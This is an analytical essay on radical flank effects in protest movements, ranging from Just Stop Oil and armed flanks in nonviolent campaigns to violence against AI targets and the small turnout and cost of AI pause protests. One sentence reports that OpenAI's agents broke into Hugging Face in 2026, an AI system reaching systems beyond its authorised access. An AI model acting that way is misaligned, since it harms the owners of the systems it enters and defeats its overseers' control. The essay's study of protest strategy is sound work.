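Studying a real campaign avoids some of the artificiality of having people read about two groups back to back. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, disrupted traffic, sporting events and museums between 2022 and 2025. Over two weeks during a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied how awareness of the group related to support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental organisation.

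Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The Fund pays for disruptive climate protests, so it has an interest in the result. In the Big Issue, the research group that did the study claims that hearing about a Just Stop Oil protest won Friends of the Earth new supporters.

The causal claim is open to doubt. People who care about the climate are more likely both to notice a climate protest and to support an environmental charity. Some people also tend to say yes in surveys, whether asked if they have heard of a group or if they support one. Surveying the same people twice controls for fixed differences between them, but someone who became more interested in climate change during that fortnight might both notice Just Stop Oil and warm to Friends of the Earth.

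Researchers who surveyed the public about Just Stop Oil's first protests, in April 2022, considered a similar comparison, between people who were more and less familiar with the group. They decided against it because it would clearly be biased, as they explained in the comments on *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Even if Just Stop Oil caused the whole increase, 3.3 percentage points is a modest effect for a campaign that made national news for weeks. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) say in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

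Berglund and colleagues also examined whether Just Stop Oil drew attention to its issue. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that had moved away from disruption, held a London march at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but newspapers paid more attention to Just Stop Oil that month. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil.

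But only about 14 per cent of articles about Just Stop Oil mentioned licences, and just 17 of 250 people in a small survey could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The government was also arguing for new licences in the summer of 2023, which would have produced many of those articles anyway. When coverage of Just Stop Oil was heaviest, it focused on the group itself, and coverage of licences didn't rise.

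Public opinion on licences didn't move in the group's favour. In May 2023, more people supported than opposed a ban on new licences, but by July more opposed it. Berglund and colleagues attribute this to the government's arguments about energy security, because the change came mainly among Conservative voters. By February 2025, opinion had returned to roughly where it started. The Labour government that took office in 2024 has kept to a ban. Just Stop Oil said it had won when it announced the end of its disruptive protests in March 2025. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have acted differently without the campaign. Two of the three had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, so they probably didn't want to play down the campaign's influence.

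So the campaign may have helped moderates by putting licences on the agenda, but most of the attention went to the radicals and their behaviour. Attention can also do harm if journalists are hostile. *Do Words Matter* (2026) measured how much people gave to a climate charity out of money they had earned in the experiment. In the main study, with 1,907 participants, people who read negative coverage of activists gave slightly less than those who read neutral coverage, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

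### Closer to the people in power

All the experiments on contrast used members of the public, so none tested whether a radical flank makes a legislator or a chief executive more willing to deal with moderates. Researchers could test this, since the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes included government officials.

Case studies come closer to an answer. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied women's groups in Texas and found that moderates gained by distancing themselves from more radical feminists. This is good evidence for the contrast explanation, because the radicals probably had few ways to hurt a state legislator. It also fits the Austrian experiment, in which the effect depended on distance. But legislators may still have worried about women's votes, and the moderates could have been the ones to deliver or withhold them.

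Simpson and colleagues count the Texas study among the correlational evidence for a positive radical flank effect, and they warn that the causation behind such evidence can run the other way. Radicals sometimes adopt harsher tactics because the moderates are winning and drawing attention away from them. The moderates' success would then coincide with radical tactics even if the radicals hadn't helped.

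Schifeling and Hoffman (2019) studied how the writer and activist Bill McKibben influenced the American climate debate by campaigning for universities and other investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. According to Dasch and colleagues' summary, the radical campaign had a positive influence on how the media framed the debate. A change in what newspapers treat as a serious proposal could help moderates even if nobody felt threatened. But the campaign was also meant to hurt companies' finances or reputations, so it isn't an example of a harmless flank. A change in media coverage also falls well short of a change in the law.

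The Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 raise the same problem. Dasch and colleagues cite a study by Shuman and others in which conservatives' predicted support for the protesters' main policy goals was higher where both violent and nonviolent protests had taken place nearby. Support for a policy is closer to what a movement wants than support for a group alone. But people living near a riot may support reform because they want the riots to stop, so this result is as consistent with fear as with contrast.

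Climate Emergency Fund also cites Olzak and Soule (2009), who found that more environmental protest was followed by more attention to environmental issues from legislators. This attention is useful to moderates, who often have a bill ready. However, legislators may turn to an issue because they are worried about voters or because they have just learned that it matters, and the amount of attention doesn't show which.

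### From sympathy to policy

The obvious objection to the experiments is that public support isn't a concession. For support to lead to one, people have to want the policy as well as like the group, and act on their sympathy, for example by donating, joining or changing their vote. Officials or companies then have to notice, care, and grant the moderates' demand instead of making a symbolic gesture.

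There is little evidence that sympathy leads to action. Simpson and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to attend the moderate climate group's event or sign its petition. Willingness averaged 53.1 out of 100 among those who had read about radical tactics and 48.9 among the others. Dasch and colleagues also measured intentions. Stating an intention is easy, and most people who say they would attend a protest don't. Haines's donors gave real money, but we don't know whether contrast was the reason.

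The evidence that liking a group leads people to want its policy looks even weaker. Simpson and colleagues asked about climate policy and about personal choices such as eating less meat. They found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause, but they didn't report an increase either. In the French experiment, support for climate policy fell. So the contrast effect may make a moderate organisation more popular without changing opinion about its demands. That would help the organisation raise funds but give legislators no new reason to vote for its bill.

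Suppose a radical campaign increases support for a moderate group by 3.3 percentage points in a constituency of 50,000 voters, or 1,650 people. If one in twenty of these new supporters would change their vote over the issue, the local politician stands to gain or lose about 80 votes, which would matter only in a very close race. The one-in-twenty figure is invented and probably too high, since few people rank the issue among their main concerns.

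Some scholars nevertheless think that movements influence policy only through public opinion. Berglund and colleagues cite Burstein's argument to this effect. They also cite Giugni's study of the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements, which found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies. On this view, the threat explanation omits an essential condition, because officials who fear disruption still need the public to tolerate a concession.

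But officials also fear losing votes, and moderates who become popular by contrast with radicals can threaten them with that loss. In that case, the radicals have helped the moderates without threatening anyone, and the official has still conceded to avoid a loss. This would refute the claim that radicals must pose the threat, but not the claim that someone must.

Under the decision rule, contrast could work without any threat, but only if it brought the concession cost down to zero or below. When the radicals are harmless, conceding doesn't reduce any danger, so elites will concede only if doing so leaves them no worse off. Contrast can lower the concession cost because granting something to a group that voters find reasonable is less embarrassing. Suppose a minister privately likes a proposal but expects a concession cost of 2 because her own party will criticize her. If contrast makes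 the proposal's supporters seem respectable and lowers that cost by 3, she comes out 1 ahead and concedes. A company with a concession cost of 15 would still lose 12 after the same reduction, so it refuses.

We should therefore expect contrast with radicals to be enough when a demand asks little of elites, or when officials were already inclined to agree. A small improvement in the moderates' image is unlikely to win a demand that would badly hurt elites, such as a halt to their main business.

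### Telling fear from contrast

Most of the existing evidence fits both explanations because the same protest can frighten officials and make moderates look good. The following observations would help distinguish the two explanations.

| Observation | If elites act out of fear | If moderates gain by contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Which moderates gain? | Those who can keep supporters from joining the radicals | Those who look reasonable, even if they have few followers |
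| Which elites concede? | Those with the most to lose from disruption | Those who can concede cheaply, whatever the disruption would cost them |
| What if the radicals are extreme but harmless? | No gain | Possibly some gain |
| What if only officials know how dangerous the radicals are? | Gain | No gain, because the public has nothing to compare |
| What if the radicals lose the ability to disrupt? | The gain ends quickly | The gain lasts as long as people remember them |

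Researchers have partly answered the question of who gains. Belgioioso and colleagues found that terrorism was associated with government concessions only for campaigns with central leadership, which supports the fear explanation if leaders use their authority to restrain supporters. The Texas study points towards contrast, although distancing doesn't distinguish the two explanations very well. Moderates who keep away from radicals look more respectable to the public, but a ruler may also find them safer to deal with, as Macías Medellín argued.

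If harmless radicals did nothing for moderates, that would be weaker evidence for the threat explanation than it seems, because the contrast explanation could predict the same result. Contrast may depend on radicals doing something that shocks people. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical demands without radical tactics did little for the moderates, even though no elites were involved.

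Comparing equally visible protests that cost their targets different amounts would be more informative. When Just Stop Oil activists threw soup at a Van Gogh painting in October 2022, they got national coverage, but neither the government nor the oil companies lost much. A strike by oil workers could get the same coverage and cost the companies far more. If moderates gained ground with ministers after both, contrast or attention would be the better explanation, and if they gained only after the strike, fear would be.

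Private warnings would separate the threat and contrast explanations even more clearly, because the public can't compare moderates with radicals it hasn't heard of. A union might tell a company confidentially that some members want to strike, and the company might settle with the union's moderate leaders before the press reported the dispute. The members who wanted to strike couldn't have made the leaders look more reasonable to the public, though they might have made them look more reasonable to the managers. Researchers would need internal records, like the cabinet papers from Northern Ireland, to find such cases.

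## When does a threat bring repression or backlash instead?

A company that receives a private warning of trouble might settle with the moderates, but it might also call the police. Repression is less politically risky for officials when the radicals have alarmed the public, and in a democracy it may win them votes. Moderates can then lose supporters and take the blame for what the radicals did, instead of gaining a concession.

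### Armed groups and peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock looked for these effects in 106 mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They counted a campaign as a success only if it removed the government or won the independence it demanded within a year of its peak, and they treated partial victories as failures. They also distinguished armed groups that grew out of a campaign from those that fought in the same country but had no part in it.

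| Armed flank | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60 per cent |
| Separate armed group | 19 | 53 per cent |
| Armed group from within the campaign | 29 | 41 per cent |

Campaigns did worst when the violence came from their own side, but the sample is small. Even if armed groups made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 60 and 41 per cent would turn up about one time in eleven. Chenoweth and Schock ran ten statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences such as democracy, state power and population. All ten estimated a lower chance of success for campaigns with an armed flank, by between 2 and 20 percentage points, but every difference could have been due to chance. The models reuse the same campaigns, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

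The two smallest estimates, of 2 and 3 points, came from the models that accounted for the number of participants. This suggests that armed groups harm peaceful campaigns mainly by reducing participation. After adjusting for the country's population, campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants on average at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others. The combined estimates imply that a campaign with a 60 per cent chance of success would have about a 50 per cent chance if it lost as many participants as campaigns with an armed flank seem to lose.

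Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, because a small campaign may turn to violence to make up for its size. So they also compared four campaigns in which low turnout can't have caused the violence, because the armed group was already active or appeared when participation was highest.

In Burma in 1988, millions of people protested against military rule while ethnic and communist rebels fought in the countryside, as they had for decades. The rebels were independent of the protests, but the government justified crushing the protests by claiming that the protesters endangered national security just as the rebels did. Some young people then left the cities to join the rebels, which weakened the peaceful movement and moved the conflict to where the army had the advantage.

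During the Defiance Campaign of 1952, South Africa's government punished moderates for violence they opposed. The African National Congress (ANC) and its allies organised mass disobedience against the apartheid laws, and the ANC's membership rose from about 7,000 to 100,000. Riots broke out that October. The organisers condemned them, but the government used them to justify both violence against all its opponents and new laws restricting meetings. The organisers ended the campaign the following April.

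Ten years later, the ANC formed an armed wing, partly because its leaders feared that more militant organisations would overtake them. The government jailed the armed wing's commanders for life, and the ANC had little presence inside the country for more than a decade.

The other two campaigns succeeded. From 1983 to 1994, South Africa's unarmed movement drew support from students, churches and foreign governments that the armed struggle couldn't attract, while the ANC's largely symbolic attacks raised activists' morale. Chenoweth and Schock judge that the armed wing helped slightly. In the Philippines, where a peaceful movement removed Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, they judge that communist guerrillas helped and harmed the movement roughly equally. Marcos cited the guerrillas to justify repressing everyone, but they also made the peaceful opposition more acceptable to wealthy Filipinos and the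 United States.

Governments responded with widespread repression in all four cases. Chenoweth and Schock found no case among them in which armed groups caused a political crisis that ended in the moderates' favour, which is the route closest to the threat explanation. But fear may have played a part that their categories don't capture. They classify the help moderates received in the Philippines as outsiders supporting a more acceptable alternative, although wealthy Filipinos had good reason to fear a communist revolution and some may have backed the moderates to prevent one.

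### Repression and timing

Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used a later version of the same campaign data. She found that radical flanks made state repression more likely and more severe, and that fewer people mobilised after the repression. But radical flanks did not necessarily harm a campaign's overall progress.

The last result is surprising if a campaign depends on having many supporters. One possible explanation is that governments repress and concede at the same time, as Northern Ireland's did in 1968 when it banned marches and announced reforms in the same month. Moderates may then win concessions while losing some of the supporters who made officials listen. This would look like progress for a year or two, and the loss would become clear only when the movement needed those supporters again.

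*Waves of Contention* (Robnett, Glasser and Trammell 2015), a study of the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, also finds that timing matters. When the state was repressing a movement heavily, the radical flank did not help before or at the peak of protest, and neither did strong ties between radicals and more moderate groups. Moderates gained by distancing themselves from radicals when there was no repression and the peak had passed or elites had already made concessions. This fits poorly with the threat explanation, because fear of the radicals should be greatest at the peak.

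Robnett and colleagues also found that radicals without formal organisation seemed to provoke repression. Organisation made a similar difference among the moderates in Belgioioso and colleagues' study. However, *Waves of Contention* covers only three movements from one country, so it can't show how common the pattern it suggests is.

### Voters who want order

Most governments in Chenoweth and Schock's study were undemocratic. In a democracy, officials must also consider how voters react to radicals and to any concession. In *Agenda Seeding*, Omar Wasow (2020) studied how voters reacted to Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violent protests lowered the Democrats' share.

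Places with riots differ from places without them in many ways, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violence on the 1968 election. After Martin Luther King's murder that April, fewer people rioted where it rained. Rain has nothing to do with a county's politics, so if drier counties later moved further towards the Republicans, the riots are a likely cause. He estimated that violent protests shifted between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans, and that this probably decided the election for Richard Nixon.

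The range is wide, and the lower end might not have changed the result. But surveys also fit Wasow's account. In Chenoweth and Schock's summary of an earlier version of his study, more people named "law and order" as the country's greatest priority when there was more violent protest, and more named civil rights when there was more nonviolent protest.

Nonviolent protests had the most influence when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Researchers on civil resistance call this backfire, meaning that a government loses support when people see it hurting peaceful protesters. If some protesters are violent, officials can present repression as self-defence, and the moderates lose the protection that public outrage would have given them.

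### Why some moderates still gain

These results may be compatible with Haines's finding that moderate civil rights groups received more money as militancy grew, because foundations don't have to win elections. In the late 1960s, a trustee who feared riots could give money to the Urban League, while a politician who feared them could win votes by promising tougher policing. The same violence could therefore bring moderates more money and lose them allies in government.

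The studies of governments also count success differently. If a government rewards moderates to stay in power, Belgioioso and colleagues record a gain, while Chenoweth and Schock record a failure. The threat explanation predicts such gains without full victory, because elites concede preemptively to keep the movement from winning everything.

Chenoweth and Schock point out that an average effect near zero can also hide gains in some campaigns and losses in others. The gains may go to moderates who can restrain the radicals. When moderates can't, officials who fear the radicals have a reason to make arrests, and in a democracy voters may reward them for it.

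By this reasoning, attacks by people acting alone are the least likely to help moderates. No group directs the attackers, so nobody can promise that a concession will stop them. There are also few enough of them that police can handle them, and their attacks shock people who might otherwise have supported the cause.

### Violence over AI

Attacks and alleged threats over AI have so far come from individuals and small groups. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI, a direct-action group, had threatened to kill people at the company's offices. In April 2026, somebody attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The same month, an attacker fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home to protest against planned data centres, according to a Guardian report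 republished by Formosa Deportiva. On 15 September 2026, vandals damaged the Montreal offices of Mila, an AI research institute.

The most serious legal consequences followed the attack on Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. According to AP's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*, he faces 19 years to life in prison on the state charges, up to 10 years on one federal charge and up to 20 years on another. His lawyer said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him. The judge agreed to a mental health evaluation.

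If his lawyer is right, the threat explanation barely applies to this attack. A group that threatens a strike can withdraw the threat once it gets what it wants, but a company can't bargain with somebody in a crisis.

Montreal police believe about ten people took part in the vandalism, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. They arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby. They later released her without charge, according to a Russian-language report citing CBC, *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»* (2026). The vandals also damaged a nearby AI company's building.

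Mila was an odd target for opponents of the AI race because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of advanced AI, and a research institute can't pause the work of the large companies. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reports that the damage came hours before a conference Mila had helped organise. The vandals may therefore have wanted publicity, but attacking people who can't grant a demand gives those who can little reason to think a concession would protect them.

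No company or government is known to have granted a pause group anything because of these incidents. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article published five days after the attack on Altman's home, describes police action and new scrutiny of the two groups, but no concession. Any later concessions will be hard to trace to the violence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which gave officials and companies a more direct reason to worry about AI.

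### Blame for peaceful groups

The accused man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said that he had never been a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said that he had joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told that it would.

These connections were slight, but they still took up the groups' time and attention. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and reporters asked her about it when she landed. She told Goldman that people were smearing her organisation by linking it to the attack. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, said some of the group's members were anxious about being associated with it.

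Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, holds their rhetoric partly responsible. In her view, people who keep saying that human extinction is imminent shouldn't be surprised when a young, anxious follower takes extreme action, even if nobody called for violence. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that climate activists have also spent decades telling the public that human survival is at stake. If such messages reliably radicalised people, we might expect violence against oil executives, but that hasn't happened. The article suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do.

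The comparison isn't conclusive, since climate campaigners usually describe a slower disaster than AI campaigners do. One man's messages aren't conclusive evidence either. But if Transformer is right, keeping worried people out of peaceful groups could make violence more likely.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, comes close to the threat explanation. He told the Guardian that violence against AI targets could grow if officials don't meet demands for accountability, transparency and democracy in governing AI. Like King's letter from Birmingham, this is a warning that officials might respond to by listening to the moderates. But it is far from clear that the attackers want what the moderates want. A transparency law might satisfy many worried voters without calming someone who expects everyone to die.

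The attack on Altman's home doesn't seem to have stopped people from joining the peaceful groups. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face break-in, and reached 681 the week an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. We don't know how many people would have joined without the attack, but news about AI seems to have affected recruitment more than the attack did.

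### PauseAI's rule and the immune response

PauseAI forbids violence and doesn't allow its members to break the law, even peacefully. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to use civil disobedience. PauseAI US also vets its volunteers and closely controls its public statements to avoid association with extreme views.

PauseAI rejects violence partly for moral reasons. After the attack on Altman's home, it said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Elmore describes the group's aim as "democratic change through democratic means", and a group that wants legislators to impose a pause also has a practical interest in respecting the law.

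PauseAI's restraint is partly strategic. In a 2024 WIRED interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, one of its leaders hoped that it would be "the moderate base" for other organisations and that people would trust it. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, said that more disruptive action wasn't justified at the time and that he wasn't the sort of person to lead a movement that broke the law. PauseAI's leaders want it to be the moderate group, though it may look like the radical flank to a policy institute that asks only for safety testing.

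Moderates who distance themselves from violence may still be blamed for it, as the organisers of South Africa's Defiance Campaign were, but they have an answer when reporters and legislators ask about it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, parted ways with its director of public engagement just over two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced of him describing an attack on AI labs as the proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want AI shut down.

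Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, extends the argument to peaceful disruption. He calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" because he expects it to provoke "an immune response" from wider society. He thinks disruption would let AI companies call the activists criminals and turn the public against the whole movement. Under the decision rule, that reaction would make repression easier and a concession more embarrassing. Disruption by a few dozen people would also add little to what companies fear.

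The evidence for backlash is stronger for violence than for peaceful disruption. Wasow found that white voters turned away from the Democrats after violent protests, but that nonviolent protests, some of them illegal, helped the party. The experiments on disruptive climate protests had conflicting results on whether such tactics damage the wider cause. Some social media users even celebrated the attack on Altman's home, although a few comments are weak evidence of what most people think.

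Fournes's argument applies even if the public doesn't turn against every protest, because AI companies have money for lobbying and advertising and could use even a small amount of bad behaviour by protesters against the movement. A young movement that most people know little about may also be easier to discredit than one whose demands they already understand.

### The case for direct action

The groups that use direct action also reject violence, but they argue that lawful rallies are too easy to ignore. Pull the Plug, a British group founded in January 2026 with about 300 members, interrupted a technology industry dinner in London where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. One activist told the Guardian that she wanted to show others they could confront technology executives and demand answers. Another member's speech at an AI conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington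 Post covered it.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, and that activists have to do it "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters that year. Neither company responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

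*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, credits much of the recent government response to climate change to groups such as Extinction Rebellion, but warns that activists can't simply copy tactics from one movement to another.

Social Change Lab, a research group, credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021, with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. The public disliked the tactics, and Insulate Britain said it had failed, but more moderate groups then made progress on insulation policy. Energy prices were also rising sharply at the time, which gave the government a separate reason to care about insulation.

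In response to people who link direct-action groups to violence, Sizemore says he thinks the attack on Altman's home makes Stop AI's peaceful protests more important, because they "give people something other than violence to do". If peaceful disruption does draw in people who might otherwise become violent, Fournes's advice could remove an outlet that makes attacks less likely. But Stop AI's own history is a reason for doubt. The co-founder accused over the November threat had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute, and he was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026. Expelling him helped protect the group's reputation but left nobody in the movement in a position to restrain him.

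## What do AI pause protests cost anyone today?

Activists who block doors and those who only march disagree about what works, but neither approach has drawn many people yet. How much companies and politicians stand to lose depends on how many protesters come, what they disrupt and how long they continue.

### Who is protesting

According to Fortune (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only a handful of people came, but PauseAI now has national groups in more than 15 countries. It wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, and it doesn't ask any country to pause alone.

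PauseAI has had very little money, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They put its total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, or about $200,000 a year. While asking for donations, they warned that PauseAI would run out of money in October 2026 and needed $300,000 a year to survive. These figures don't include PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders.

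Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Its members sit in front of doors and expect the police to arrest them. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that police arrested three of them for trespassing at OpenAI in February 2025. In August 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. Formosa Deportiva describes her as probably the first anti-AI protester to go to jail for direct action.

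Michaël Trazzi, one of the 2025 hunger strikers, founded Stop the AI Race, which organises marches and rallies. In March 2026, the group demanded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly commit to pausing development, according to Futurism. By November, it had turned to Presidents Trump and Xi, asking for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

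Pull the Plug, the British group that interrupted the technology industry dinner, also takes part in ordinary marches. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* says that Harry Atkinson set it up at the end of 2025. Its organisers say their anonymous funder works in the AI industry. The group helped PauseAI UK organise a march in London in February 2026, although the two groups disagree over direct action.

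### How many people came

The largest pause protests have drawn a few hundred people. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 at the February march and called it the largest protest ever focused specifically on AI. Later marches may have been larger, but Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, and Yeni Şafak, writing about London in November, both report only "hundreds" of marchers.

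Other protests have been much smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside the software company Salesforce's conference. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes a rally of about the same size at OpenAI, part of a walkout in 50 American cities. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a new group whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and labour unions.

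The most disruptive protest of the autumn took place on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 100 people rallied, and Stop AI members then blocked the front doors of the company's building (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

| Date in 2026 | Place | Turnout | What protesters did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 28 February | London | More than 300 | Marched past AI companies' offices | PauseAI |
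| A weekend in March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Rallied outside Anthropic | Futurism |
| Saturday 11 July | San Francisco | "Hundreds" | Marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hunter |
| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | Rallied outside the Dreamforce conference | Torrez |
| Tuesday 20 October | San Francisco | About two dozen | Rallied outside OpenAI | KQED |
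| Saturday 14 November | San Francisco | About 150 | Rallied outside OpenAI, then marched | La Nación |
| A weekend in November | London | "Hundreds" | Marched | Yeni Şafak |
| Thursday 19 November | San Francisco | More than 100 | Rallied outside Anthropic and blocked its front doors; police arrested four | Pho |

All the larger marches took place at weekends, which helps turnout because most people are off work, but means few staff are in the office to be disrupted. The weekday rallies drew fewer people, except for the one on the day of Anthropic's listing.

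These counts are rough and depend on when they were made. Only about three dozen people were outside Anthropic at 11 a.m. on the day of the listing, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which relays a Guardian report. The crowd later passed 100, but Pho found that it had thinned greatly by the time of the arrests. So most of the people who came to the rally weren't there for the blockade.

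The San Francisco protest on 14 November was one of about 20 that Stop the AI Race organised around the world that day. About 100 people marched in Paris. If turnout was similar in the other cities, around 2,000 people took part in total, but that is probably too high because Paris and San Francisco are among the movement's strongest cities.

Only three people took part in the hunger strikes of September 2025: Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI, Trazzi, and Denys Sheremet, who fasted alongside Trazzi. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after he fainted. Several technology publications covered the strikes.

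### What a protest costs a company

An ordinary rally barely affects a company's work. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a weekday protest against military AI outside OpenAI in early 2026. People who appeared to be staff avoided eye contact with the protesters, and were probably uncomfortable, but they could still walk in and out of the building.

Stop AI's blockade probably cost more, though none of the companies has published a figure. For example, if a blockade made 500 employees lose half an hour each, and their time is worth $300 an hour, the company would lose $75,000. Paying 20 extra guards $75 an hour for ten hours would add $15,000, for a total of $90,000.

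The largest AI companies now have annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $95,000 a minute, so the blockade would cost it slightly less than one minute's revenue. The cost may be lower, since many employees could use another door or work from home. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, the loss would be less than ten minutes' revenue.

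Protests could do more damage if they persuaded people to leave the company or not to join it. If replacing a senior researcher costs $2 million, one resignation would cost as much as 22 blockades. The best-known recent resignation isn't evidence that protests cause people to leave, though. According to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought AI leaders were behaving irresponsibly, two months before he joined the crowd outside its offices.

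David Krueger, an AI professor who spoke at a protest that day, doubted that it would influence Anthropic's staff. He said some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. He wants the protests to work, so he had no obvious reason to play down their influence. But he could see only how staff behaved in public, and staff with doubts may not share them with a protester.

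### Can a protest move a share price?

Activists or journalists could easily credit a protest if a company's shares fell on the same day. Anthropic's listing is a poor test of whether protests lower share prices, because there was no earlier market price to compare with and the price of a newly listed company can change a lot in its first few hours for many reasons.

The blockade also probably came too late to have much influence on that day's trading, since American stock markets close at 1 p.m. in San Francisco and Pho saw protesters in handcuffs by 2.30 p.m. Anthropic had already sold about $81 billion of shares, according to UA.News, so the protesters can't have reduced the amount it raised.

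A blockade's cost is also very small next to Anthropic's value. Reported values after the listing range from $1.7 trillion to $2 trillion. If investors expected a $90,000 blockade every week for the next ten years, they would expect the company to lose about $47 million. That is less than 0.003 per cent of even the lower valuation, too small to distinguish from the ordinary movement of a share price.

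A protest could move the share price much further if investors took it as a sign of something larger, such as a strict new law. To test this, researchers would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies after several protests, leaving out days with other important news. This would be harder for the marches in the table, because markets are closed at weekends and both OpenAI and Anthropic were private during most of them. Google's and Meta's shares trade publicly, but a Saturday march past their London offices is a small event for such large companies. Brayden King's study of boycotts gives little reason to expect an effect, since he found that demonstrations brought media coverage but didn't affect the share price.

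Investors also already knew about the risks the protesters raised. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares, said it wouldn't be safe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision. Coxon wanted to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more advanced versions of themselves, not to put investors off. He told reporters, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest."

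### What a protest costs politicians and the police

A protest outside a company's office takes up little of politicians' time, but they may worry about the protesters' votes. There are too few protesters now for those votes to matter much. London elects 75 MPs, so even if everyone at the February march had lived there, each MP would have had about four of them as constituents on average. Some of the marchers probably didn't live in London, and some already supported other parties and wouldn't have switched to their MP's.

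Emails from constituents can be easier for politicians to notice than marches. According to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI's supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries during a campaign about an international AI summit in India. In a later campaign, its French group estimated that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails to selected decision-makers. If those emails went to 100 people, each would have received about ten. A legislator's staff can answer ten emails in an afternoon, but that many on an obscure subject might still lead the legislator to look into it.

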